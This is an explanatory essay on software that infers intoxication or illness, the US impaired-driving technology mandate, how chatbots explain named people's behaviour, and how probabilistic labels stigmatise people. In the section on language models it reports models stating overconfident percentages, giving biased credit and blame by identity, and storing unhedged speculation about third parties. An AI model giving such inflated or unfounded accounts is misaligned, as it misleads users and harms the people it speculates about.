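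A police officer may judge slurred speech no better than software does, but can also ask the driver about diabetes, look for a medical bracelet and use a breath test. It is hard to establish how often trained officers mistake illness for intoxication. The drug-recognition studies that Kane criticised cannot provide this rate, because officers in the field study judged only people whom colleagues had already arrested and screened.

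### What a positive result means

In the earlier example of 10,000 video calls, only 8% of the speakers whom the alcohol detector flagged were drunk. If its specificity rose from 90% to 95% and its sensitivity stayed at 90%, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 drunk speakers and 495 of the 9,900 sober ones, so 15% of the flagged speakers would be drunk.

The 495 sober people are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 have an illness that affects speech or movement, and the detector flags 60% of them.

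| | People | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intoxicated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Sober, with such an illness | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Sober, without one | 9,700 | 375 | 3.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 5.9% |

In this invented example, a flagged person is more likely to be ill than drunk, although most flagged people are neither. The detector's overall specificity is still 95%. If its developer had tested it only on healthy volunteers, the measured specificity would have been 96%, and the test would not have revealed the 60% error rate among ill people.

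The proportion of drunk people in a study also affects how reliable a detector appears. In the walking data that Uche and colleagues used, about 22% of the samples came from drunk people, and 82% of the model's positive results were correct. If only 1% of people were drunk, about 12% would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Inferring illness from a voice or a phone

Software can also look for the illness itself. *The Effectiveness of Supervised Machine Learning in Screening and Diagnosing Voice Disorders*, a review of 13 studies, combined results for three machine-learning methods and found an average sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 93%. The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so a clinic could not assume that its software would match the average. Even if it did, a flagged person would have only a 22% chance of having a voice disorder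 if 2% of the people screened had one.

Adding an illness detector to an alcohol detector would not necessarily help a manager tell intoxication from illness. If an employee slurs on a call, both programs might flag her. One would have been trained to distinguish drunk speech from sober speech, and the other to distinguish disordered voices from healthy ones. Neither would have been trained to distinguish drunk voices from disordered ones, so the manager could not tell from their scores which explanation was right.

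Inferring depression from phone use involves a similar problem. Someone who goes out less, stays up later and sends fewer messages may be depressed, or may have a new baby or a broken ankle. A doctor whose patient has agreed to such monitoring can treat a change as a reason to ask how the patient is. An employer who sees the same data has no comparable way to check, and the employee may have good reasons not to discuss her health with him.

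### Comparing people with themselves

Software can compare a person with strangers or with earlier recordings of the same person. There is a good argument for using earlier recordings to detect alcohol intoxication from speech. *Speaker-Dependent Feature Generalizability for the Detection of Alcohol Intoxication* points out that alcohol affects speech control differently in different people. The study modelled 97 speakers separately and found that consonant changes tended to be useful for more of them than vowel changes.

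Greer and colleagues subtracted each driver's sober recording from the test recordings, but this made little difference. With only 18 drivers, the study is weak evidence against personal baselines in general, but it does show that one sober sample may not be enough.

Uche and colleagues rescaled each person's movements to that person's own average before the model classified them. The 93% accuracy therefore depends on having other data about the same person, which a police officer who stops a stranger would not have. It does not show that a phone could judge anyone from five seconds of walking alone.

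A personal baseline is most useful for lasting conditions, such as the speech impediment in the earlier example. It would not distinguish a stroke from intoxication, because both can change someone's speech suddenly. Multiple sclerosis falls between these cases, since its symptoms can last for years but also flare up.

The earlier recordings must also come from times when the person was sober and well. If someone drinks before most of the recorded calls, the software may treat drunk speech as normal and flag the sober calls. Keeping such recordings also puts the person's privacy at risk. Deuber and colleagues chose not to personalise their system, and it needs only the last 60 seconds of data, which the car can process on board.

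### The US requirement for new cars

The 2021 US law on impaired driving requires a system that works without any action by the driver, which rules out the breathalysers that some convicted drunk drivers must blow into before starting their cars. If the system monitors driving, it could lawfully stop a sick driver as well as a drunk one, because the law does not require it to identify the cause of the impairment. If it measures alcohol, it would be much less likely to mistake a diabetic driver for a drunk one.

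No system that passively detects alcohol impairment in drivers is ready for general sale, according to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA has worked with an industry group since 2008 on sensors that detect alcohol in a driver's breath or through the skin of a finger. Several states have tried breath sensors in official vehicles, but no car in production can passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration is at or above 0.08%. Most existing driver cameras are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness, and NHTSA knew of only one announced effort to bring a camera system for alcohol to production cars.

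Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that roughly one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver. A system with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity that made one decision per trip would correctly stop about 127 million drunk trips and wrongly stop about 227 million sober ones, so only 36% of its interventions would be correct.

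NHTSA says that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Its own count of 227 billion trips implies a larger total, since 0.1% of that is 227 million. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim accuracy close to 99.9%. But 12,429 people died in 2023 in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more.

NHTSA must also write a test that gives the same result whichever manufacturer runs it. Its engineers have built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath and are considering a similar one for touch sensors. Camera systems would need different tests, because they infer that a driver has been drinking from alcohol's effects on the driver. A fair test of those systems would have to include sober people with illnesses that cause similar effects.

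Dingell and Lujan complained in a 2025 letter (*Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*) that NHTSA had missed its deadline of 15 November 2024 for a final rule. The law permits an extension of up to three years, but NHTSA's February 2026 report gave no date for a rule. The requirement remains in force. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block its funding (Dallas Express, *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*), and a separate bill to repeal it was still in committee, according to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*.

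Contrary to popular claims, the technology will not be compulsory in 2027 cars, and the government will not be able to switch cars off remotely (Hughes, 2026, *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*). Some manufacturers may install it before they have to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates new cars, plans to include features to prevent impaired driving in the criteria for its top award by 2030.

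## How do language models explain the behaviour of named people?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explains a named person's behaviour by writing a plausible account from whatever information the user supplies. There is little evidence on how often these accounts are right, and the confidence models attach to their answers is often too high.

Suppose Maria's manager has no software for analysing calls. He pastes a transcript into a chatbot, mentions that she was off sick last Friday and that a colleague finds her moody, and asks what is going on with her. The chatbot might answer that she is probably burnt out and, if asked how sure it is, say 70%. An alcohol detector could not have given that answer, because it does not detect burnout and cannot use a colleague's opinion of her.

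| | Alcohol detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Recordings of one kind | Anything the user types or uploads |
| Causes considered | Fixed by the designer | Chosen afresh for each answer |
| Output | A score | A written explanation, sometimes with a percentage |
| How to test it | Breath-test a sample of callers | Establish the true cause in a sample of every kind of case that users ask about |

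One advantage of this flexibility is that the model can use what the manager tells it, for example that Maria has just been to the dentist. But an answer that discusses only burnout and illness in effect rules out every other explanation. Someone checking a detector can inspect its list, whereas a chatbot's list may change when the manager rephrases his question.

Researchers can properly test inferences about mental states under much more controlled conditions. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places. They set each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs about which places were open, so they could check their model's inferences against them. They point out that real-world data doesn't include people's true preferences and beliefs. Maria's manager doesn't have this information either.

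### Colleagues, public figures and remembered profiles

In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot assistant could answer questions about people's mood in a Teams video meeting from what they had said. *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024), an article on the trade site Office 365 for IT Pros, reported that it could "infer emotions, make evaluations, discuss personal traits". Administrators could block such answers for chosen users. In March 2026 Microsoft extended the block to everyone, the same site reported in *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026). Copilot now declines even to name the participant who made the most positive contribution.

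Microsoft reports that its German works council, which represents staff, at first resisted Copilot, partly because people could interpret some of its responses as evaluations of individual employees' performance.

One reader of the trade site objected that users will still misjudge each other, but without a second opinion from AI. The objection has some force, because a chatbot can suggest causes that a manager has not considered, such as a bad microphone. But the manager could get the same suggestions by asking what might make anyone slur on a call, without naming Maria. The block applies only to Copilot, so a manager can still paste the transcript into another chatbot.

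When a user asks why a senator resigned, the model may have thousands of news articles to draw on, far more evidence than it would have about a private person. But much of that material is commentary by people who didn't know the senator's motives, so the model may present a popular theory as the explanation.

Some chatbots also keep notes about users between conversations. Suppose a man complains that his sister has missed dinner again, and the chatbot suggests that she may be drinking. If it then stores "sister has a drinking problem", leaving out the "may", that note could affect its advice months later. The sister, who has never used the chatbot, does not know that the note exists.

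### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

Language models can explain the same event differently depending on whom it happened to. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested this with 140,000 prompts. They used GPT-4o to write 400 templates about success and failure in ten areas, such as education, sport and work, and inserted names with a nationality, race or religion. In one prompt, "Wei, a Chinese, won a national math competition". The model being tested then had to choose effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the explanation.

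To measure whether a model favoured causes in the person or in the situation, they calculated

d = (*p*<sub>effort</sub> + *p*<sub>ability</sub>) − (*p*<sub>difficulty</sub> + *p*<sub>luck</sub>)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to that cause. Suppose, to invent some figures, that Wei fails an exam and a model gives 40% to low effort, 20% to low ability, 30% to a hard exam and 10% to bad luck. Then *d* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If *d* is zero when James fails the same exam, Wei is getting more of the blame. After a success, a higher *d* means more credit.

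The three main models were Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Aya, the smallest, mostly chose difficulty and luck, while the other two relied most on effort. When Raj and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama, larger models also tended to favour causes within the person.

Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. Some of their results fit this conclusion. For example, when a prompt described two people succeeding at the same task, Qwen tended to attribute East Asians' success to outside causes.

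The evidence that identity affects the explanation is better than the evidence for any simple rule about who benefits. The models often attributed the failures of French, German, Japanese and Korean people to internal causes. In the paired prompts they also did this for white people, which Raj and colleagues acknowledge is the reverse of real-world power relations. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal attributions than men from the same groups. The significance tests on prompts about one person can't show that the models treat groups differently, because they only test whether *d* differs from zero for a group. A model that always favoured effort would produce significant results even if it treated every group the same.

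Small changes in wording also affected which cause Llama chose. When Raj and colleagues replaced phrases of the form "X, a [nationality]" with "X, who is [nationality]", between 1% and 20% of its choices changed, depending on the nationality and the topic. They reasonably treat this as stable enough for comparing groups. It is less reassuring for someone whose manager relies on a single answer, because a slight rewording might have changed it.

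These models are now old, and the test made them choose between four causes, which don't cover every case. Raj and colleagues give the example of Mary, who didn't win an award in a maths competition because she hadn't entered it. The prompts also contain so little information that no answer can be shown to be correct, and the sensible reply to most of them would be "I can't tell". Chatbot users get open-ended answers, which Raj and colleagues leave to future work.

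Combining effort with ability also means that *d* rises by the same amount whether the explanation is that Maria isn't trying or that she finds the work hard. A manager who thinks she isn't trying will probably treat her worse than one who thinks she finds the work hard.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) addresses a different bias, in which a model neglects a writer's goals or circumstances. In one example, a tweet posted during a wildfire addresses anyone with horses in need of shelter and gives a link. Llama 3 classified the writer as seeking help when prompted simply to think step by step, but correctly classified the writer as offering help when prompted to describe the writer's goal first.

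They report that hints of this kind helped three older open models classify disaster tweets more accurately. But the model writes the hint from the same tweet, so the hint adds no new evidence. It helps when the text already reveals the goal and the model has missed it. If the manager asked a chatbot to work out Maria's goal before explaining her behaviour, the explanation would be based on another guess.

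The role a prompt assigns can also affect the explanation. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in AI agents that work together and proposes a way to reduce it. A manager who tells a chatbot to act as an HR investigator may therefore get more explanations based on Maria's character than he otherwise would.

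### Blame and motives in newer tests

Newer models still often disagree with people about blame, even when they have the facts. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame someone deserved, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two buildings, unaware that one has workers inside. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building anyway.

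The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the human annotators, two psychology experts, 58% of the time. The researchers kept only questions on which both experts had agreed, so hard cases can't explain all of the model's disagreements with them. An exact match on a four-level scale is a strict test, though. Grok-4.3's rankings of the people within each constructed story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' rankings. Larger open models generally agreed with the experts more than smaller ones did.

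Yu and colleagues also examined the internal workings of five small models and found signals that tracked whether a person had acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. Strengthening these signals made the models assign more blame, as psychological theories predict. The evidence was weakest for signals that tracked whether the person could have prevented the outcome. That question matters a great deal in Maria's case, because she could have declined a drink but not prevented a stroke.

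A model can also agree with people about someone's character but disagree about that person's motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared how five models and 867 people, in two groups, judged a fictional doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models broadly matched people's ranking of the doctor's moral character across these choices.

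The models rated the doctor's motives much more favourably than people did. On a six-point scale, people in one group rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01), and 0.66 points more eager to harm a colleague. Every model gave the doctor who reported the fraud a higher rating for wanting to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Averaged over the whole study, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostile motives 1.07 points lower.

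The doctor is fictional, so neither the people nor the models can be right about the motives. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old. But the result is a reason not to judge a chatbot's explanations by whether its overall verdict seems fair. A user who asks why a real official leaked a document could get a sensible moral assessment along with motives that few people would have suggested.

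### Personality from posts and conversations

Researchers have more often tested whether language models can infer lasting traits. In an early study, Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate Facebook users' personalities from their posts. Horiuchi reports that the estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33 for individual traits. That is about as weak as the link between reported emotions and facial expressions. Both models are now obsolete, and the study didn't test live conversations or decisions such as hiring.

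Later work with ChatGPT-4 found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026). The model's confidence scores were a poor guide to its accuracy. Other researchers have used interviews instead of social media posts. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) introduces a set of 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences and also completed a personality questionnaire. Such interviews are closer to what a chatbot with a memory might learn about its user.

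Even an accurate trait score would not explain a particular act. Conscientious people sometimes miss deadlines, and their conscientiousness is then a reason to look for another cause. A chatbot that had stored "disorganised" as a user's trait might attribute a missed deadline to that trait without considering other causes.

### Does the stated confidence mean anything?

A chatbot usually generates a percentage as it generates the rest of its answer, rather than calculating it as in Maria's table. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Tests find that the stated figures are often unreliable, though the paper's claim is too sweeping to describe every model.

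The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models such as GPT-4 were overconfident. Small models can be much more overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

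Stronger models can still be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 leading models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a random guesser who reports the true chance of being right. For example, on questions with four options, a random guesser who always reports 25% confidence scores about 0.19, while a model that is right 60% of the time but always reports 100% scores 0.40.

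Those questions covered subjects such as mathematics and spatial reasoning, and some were unknowable, but none of the four categories was about people's behaviour. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a closer test. In it, six leading models tried to match three short texts to the three real people who wrote them, given each person's age and gender. The teenager had written in a formal style, and most models confidently chose the wrong author. When the researchers pointed out the error, the model that had been the least accurate and most confident in the blind test gave a detailed, fluent account of what had gone wrong.

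Three texts are far too few to estimate an error rate. The study does show that a good explanation of a mistake is no sign of good judgement. This matters to a manager who tests a chatbot by asking it to justify its answer.

Models have some usable information about their own reliability. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared two measures of a model's confidence in conversations: the figure the model stated, and the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The probability was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The stated figure changed mainly as the conversation went on, not in response to evidence, and mostly in one small model. If a user keeps asking about Maria, a rising percentage therefore does not necessarily mean a stronger case.

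Developers can also recalibrate a model's stated confidence against known answers. For resignations, they would need many cases in which the real motive is known, and even the person who resigned may not be a reliable source.

### Do models decline when the evidence is thin?

Some models decline to answer when they are unsure, but the confidence they require before answering can be low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was free to abstain, but became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers told it to require more confidence than that, it abstained more often.

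If the same threshold applied to Maria's original list, the model would probably decline to name a cause, because none has a probability above 28%. But if it considered only alcohol and "none of these", alcohol would reach 55%, as in the earlier calculation, and the model would probably answer. A rule about when to abstain therefore can't protect Maria from being wrongly blamed if the model fails to consider other causes. The experiment also doesn't show how Gemma would respond to an open question about a colleague, where a user may want a story more than a correct answer.

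### What developers' rules cover

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Anthropic uses a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train its chatbot Claude. The wording of such documents can therefore affect how a model answers a manager who asks about a named employee.

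OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells models not to respond to requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if it is available online. For public figures, models may give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". The rule's examples concern contact details and identifiers, such as a mayor's personal phone number or employees' home addresses.

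The privacy rule is easier to apply to facts than to guesses. A politician's published memoir about recovering from alcoholism seems fair material for an answer. If a user asks whether another politician was drunk in an interview, the model has no private record to withhold, but a speculative "probably" could do as much damage as a leaked medical file. The rule's examples don't cover such guesses. Elsewhere the document lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors that models can make, and recommends expressing uncertainty and avoiding mistakes in reasoning. Damaging errors about people have already led to defamation suits.

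The document is more permissive about text that users supply. A model may summarise, translate or classify it even if it contains sensitive details, provided it doesn't add new disallowed content. If Maria mentions her medication in an email, the model may include that in a summary for her manager. Adding a diagnosis she never mentioned would go beyond material "drawn from the user's own input". This line is sensible for summaries but less clear for classification, since a manager could ask the model to classify her emails as engaged or disengaged.

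One of the document's examples resembles the manager's question, although it illustrates a rule against abuse. A user complains that he hates his coworker, who types very slowly. The approved reply sympathises with the user and offers no theory about the coworker. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

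## What does a probabilistic label do to the person who receives it?

A probabilistic label can lower other people's opinion of someone even when the stated probability is small, and the harm depends on the suggested cause as well as the probability. There is better evidence on how people react to labels than on what happens to the people labelled. Among young people at high risk of psychosis, the closest well-studied case, the stigma of symptoms seems to do more harm than the stigma of the label.

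### How people read "unlikely" and "19%"

Software could describe the chance that Maria had been drinking as "19%", "unlikely" or "a small possibility". People give such phrases similar numerical values but draw different conclusions from them, according to *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues. In one experiment, 301 UK residents each read one of four phrases about the chance of a flood, estimated the probability it conveyed, and chose a reason to complete the sentence, such as the area being close to the river or far from it.

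| Phrase | Average probability readers gave it | Readers who chose a reason against a flood |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% |

In a later experiment with 802 people, a numerical range of 10–33% also drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen. A manager who reads "Alcohol, 19%" may therefore think of reasons why Maria might have been drinking, such as a client lunch, while one who reads "alcohol is unlikely" would think of reasons why she had not.

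Wording can affect actions too. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate an area if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that it had "a small probability". Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A manager may take "unlikely" as advice to drop the matter, whereas "19%" gives him a better idea of the odds but less guidance on what to do.

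Words for probability are also imprecise. In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel report that for some doctors the meaning of "possible" spans 63 percentage points. When probabilities are expressed in words, people tend to overestimate low ones and underestimate high ones. Putting numbers in brackets after the phrases used by the UN's climate panel raised agreement with the intended meaning from 28% to only 54%.

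A hedge can even backfire. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, found that people judge a "possible" medical condition to be more probable when it is more severe, so "possibly deaf" sounds more likely than "possibly sleepless". They argue that listeners take the word as a polite way of breaking bad news. A manager who reads that Maria was "possibly" drunk might likewise take the word for tact, especially from a chatbot that is always polite.

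### Questions and innuendo

People can damage someone's reputation without asserting anything. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers who hear a leading question assume the questioner has evidence for what it implies. If Maria's manager asks her in front of colleagues how much she drank at lunch, they may conclude that he knows something. People who answer such questions also tend to cooperate with the questioner, so their answers can seem to confirm the suggestion.

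In experiments published in 1981, Wegner and his colleagues also found that readers thought worse of a person after seeing a newspaper headline phrased only as a question about whether that person was linked to wrongdoing.

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, found a similar effect with news reports about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator. Innuendo about why he had resigned lowered readers' opinions of him. The researchers balanced the groups on how crooked participants already thought the government was, so differences in cynicism are unlikely to explain the result.

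A list of percentages can work as innuendo too. If the designer fixed the five categories in advance, alcohol appears on the list for every call, even when its probability is close to zero. Maria's manager may still assume that alcohol is listed because something in her call suggested it.

### What people infer from "because"

An explanation of the form "E because C" also gives people an idea of whether C was normal. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, tested this with animated scenes. In one, Billy and Suzy share an office with a motion detector. Their boss tells one of them to come in at nine the next morning and the other to stay away. Both come in, and the detector goes off.

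Some participants learned that the detector goes off only if both people enter, and others learned that one person is enough. They then chose between the explanations "because Billy entered" and "because Suzy entered". Another version used colliding balls, one of which was unlikely to get past an obstacle. Across both versions, 89% of participants named the abnormal cause (the person who broke the rule or the unlikely ball) when both causes were necessary, but only 32% did when either was enough.

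Participants then read someone else's explanation without knowing which cause was abnormal. On a scale where higher numbers meant more confidence that the named cause was the abnormal one, they averaged 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was enough. These averages roughly match Bayes' rule. If speakers name the rule-breaker 89% of the time, and Billy and Suzy are equally likely to have broken the rule, a listener who hears "because Billy entered" should be 89% confident that Billy broke it. When either person is enough, the listener should be 32% confident.

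Suppose that Maria slurred because a glass of wine reacted with a new antihistamine, and neither would have had this effect alone. "She slurred because she had been drinking" would suggest that the wine was the unusual or improper part, even if she has a glass with lunch every day and only the medicine was new. If the manager thought that either one would have been enough, he might lean towards the opposite conclusion, that drinking is normal for her. The software would have calculated neither conclusion. The experiment doesn't show how much the word "probably" would weaken such inferences, because its explanations didn't include it.

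### When the label turns out to be wrong

People often keep relying on an explanation after someone withdraws it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, then read that no evidence incriminated the company. They still tended to agree that the company should take responsibility.

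One theory is that a retraction leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened, and that they prefer a complete but false account to an incomplete one. Nyhan and Reifler (2013) found in *Which Corrections Work?*, a report on political myths, that offering another cause works better than just saying the first one is false. A negative breath test would rule out alcohol, but Maria's manager still wouldn't know why she slurred her words. A dentist's appointment card would give him another explanation, so it might do more for her reputation.

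Corrections seem to work better for accusations about a person than for explanations of events. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave people 27 statements about a man called John. Most were neutral, but one accused him of something such as having an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read that this was untrue. In two of the three experiments, they then rated John as though they had never read the accusation. In the third, it still lowered their opinion of him.

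Labels may be harder to correct than accusations about a single act. Mickelberg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression continued to affect people's judgements of a patient after a clear retraction. They suggest that the effect persisted because the diagnosis fitted existing beliefs about mental illness. In another study they cite, a false claim that a politician had taken money from a convicted felon had a lasting effect only on supporters of the opposing party. A manager who already suspects that remote workers drink during the day may therefore keep judging an employee by a mistaken alcohol label after it has been corrected.

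It is less clear whether hedged labels are harder to correct than flat accusations. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) compared implied and explicit claims. According to Pacific Standard's account of the study, *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, a correction had less effect on readers of a story that only implied a son's guilt than on readers of one that said he was a suspect. Later experiments with three scenarios found no such difference.

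### Why the same 20% costs more for some causes

The psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that people's reactions to someone's failure depend on whether they think the person could have controlled its cause. They tend to feel sympathy for someone who fails because of illness, and anger at someone who fails because of drunkenness or laziness.

Suppose software gives 100 employees a 20% probability of being ill and another 100 a 20% probability of being drunk, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. The 80 people in the first group who aren't ill may get some sympathy they don't need, but the 80 in the second group who are sober may be suspected of misconduct. A calibration test doesn't measure this difference, so both labels would get the same perfect result. Whether an accurate probability can itself wrong someone is a separate moral question.

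The reaction can also depend on what led to the cause. Tiredness attracts more sympathy if Maria was up all night with a sick child than if she was at a party. The label "tiredness" doesn't distinguish the two, so her manager has to guess.

Blame is only part of stigma. *Creating a hierarchy of mental health stigma* reports an online survey in which people rated descriptions of nine people, each with a different psychiatric diagnosis. Schizophrenia and antisocial personality disorder attracted the most stigma, and depression, generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder the least. Fear predicted stigma for most of the diagnoses, while believing that the person was responsible for their symptoms predicted it for only a minority. An employer who doesn't blame a driver for having epilepsy may still be afraid to let him drive.

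Labels that reduce blame can also make people more pessimistic. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 261 and 684 participants, on how people see someone with mild problems. Adding a diagnostic label made participants more likely to think the person needed professional treatment. There was some evidence that it also increased empathy and support for special allowances at work. But with the label, participants also tended to think the person had less control over the problems and was less likely to recover.

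Nick Haslam has described a trade-off in biological explanations of mental illness, which can reduce blame while making recovery seem less likely. German psychology students reacted similarly in *Beyond case vignettes*. They thought behaviour with a diagnostic label was less blameworthy than the same behaviour without one, but a stronger sign that the person depends on outside help.

A manager who thinks Maria has a neurological illness may therefore treat her more kindly and still pass her over for promotion. These are average effects, and her own manager may react differently. A systematic review summarised by The Mental Elf, a website about mental health research, found that responses to labels varied even for the same diagnosis.

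### People at high risk of psychosis

Psychiatrists already use a probabilistic label, "at clinical high risk for psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, for example through hallucinations or delusions. The label applies to people who have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, or who have a family history of psychosis and are coping less well than before.

Most people who meet these criteria don't develop psychosis while researchers follow them. Raballo, Poletti and Preti (2026), in *Familial high-risk (FHR) for severe mental illness in clinical high-risk for psychosis*, combined 93 studies and found that 18.7% did, almost the same as the probability of alcohol on Maria's list. The share rises with longer follow-up. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis*, found 14% after one year, 25% after three and 35% after ten.

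The label is still informative. *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* compares help-seekers who met the criteria with those who did not. In one of its studies, 72 of the 434 who met the criteria developed psychosis within six months, and none of the other 494 did.

The public seems to pay little attention to the words "at risk". *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth* (Yang, Grivel and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which labels such as "psychosis risk" provoked about as much fear and desire for distance as "schizophrenia". Accurate information about the chance of developing psychosis made young adults less inclined to keep their distance. That is a good argument for giving the number, though a number can also draw attention to the possible bad outcome.

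### The label and the symptoms

Yang and colleagues recruited 150 people aged 12 to 35 who met the high-risk criteria at three US clinics. Most of their analysis covers the 113 who said someone had told them they were at risk of psychosis or schizophrenia, or that they thought so themselves.

The researchers asked matching questions about two kinds of stigma, one from "being told I am at-risk for or developing psychosis" and the other from "my symptoms and experiences". This let them compare people's feelings about the label with their feelings about the problems that had led to it.

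| Kind of stigma | Range of scores | Symptoms | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | 3 to 12 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy | 0 to 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Discrimination | 5 to 25 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Participants were more ashamed of their symptoms but more secretive about the label. The difference in discrimination could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether stigma was linked to self-esteem, loss of social support and several measures of quality of life. After allowing for the severity of symptoms, they found nine links. Eight involved symptom stigma, including one favourable link, in which people who kept their symptoms more secret were more satisfied with their health. The ninth involved the label, as people who had experienced more discrimination because of it had lower self-esteem.

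This is a good reason to doubt strong claims that labels cause most of the harm. If Maria's colleagues hear her slur on a call, they may think less of her whether or not software has analysed it. Switching the software off won't remove that stigma, and an employer might do more good by teaching staff that slurred speech has many causes.

The study doesn't show that labels are harmless. Counting significant links doesn't directly test which kind of stigma matters more. A broader analysis also found a stronger association for symptom stigma, but the label still played some role. The data come from a single point in time, so low self-esteem might lead people to report more stigma rather than result from it. Participants had typically received the label less than a month earlier, which left little time for it to affect friendships or jobs.

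Some of the "symptom" stigma may also come from other labels. Yang and colleagues point out that their questions about labels covered only psychosis risk, not words such as "depressed" or "weird", which may matter more to a teenager. The participants were also patients of specialist clinics, whose staff may have helped them cope with the label.

Software can also flag behaviour that nobody else has noticed. If a program detects a slight change in Maria's speech that her colleagues can't hear, the symptom itself brings her no stigma, so any loss of reputation comes from the label.

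### Changing the name

Renaming a risk can improve how people see the person at risk. Koren, Radin-Gilboa and colleagues (2018), in *Can the stigmatizing risks of the ‘at-risk’ state be reduced*, tested this in two experiments that described a fictional adolescent with either mild or severe early symptoms. They took the idea from other areas of medicine, where doctors say "high-risk pregnancy" rather than "miscarriage risk syndrome".

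In the first experiment, 125 members of the public read that the adolescent had either "psychosis risk" or "high-risk reality testing". Reality testing is the ability to tell what is real from what is not. In the second, 254 mental health professionals read either "attenuated psychosis" or "reality-testing loss". Both groups rated the adolescent's self-image more favourably and were more hopeful when the label referred to reality testing. They also thought the adolescent was more likely to seek help and had a greater need for care.

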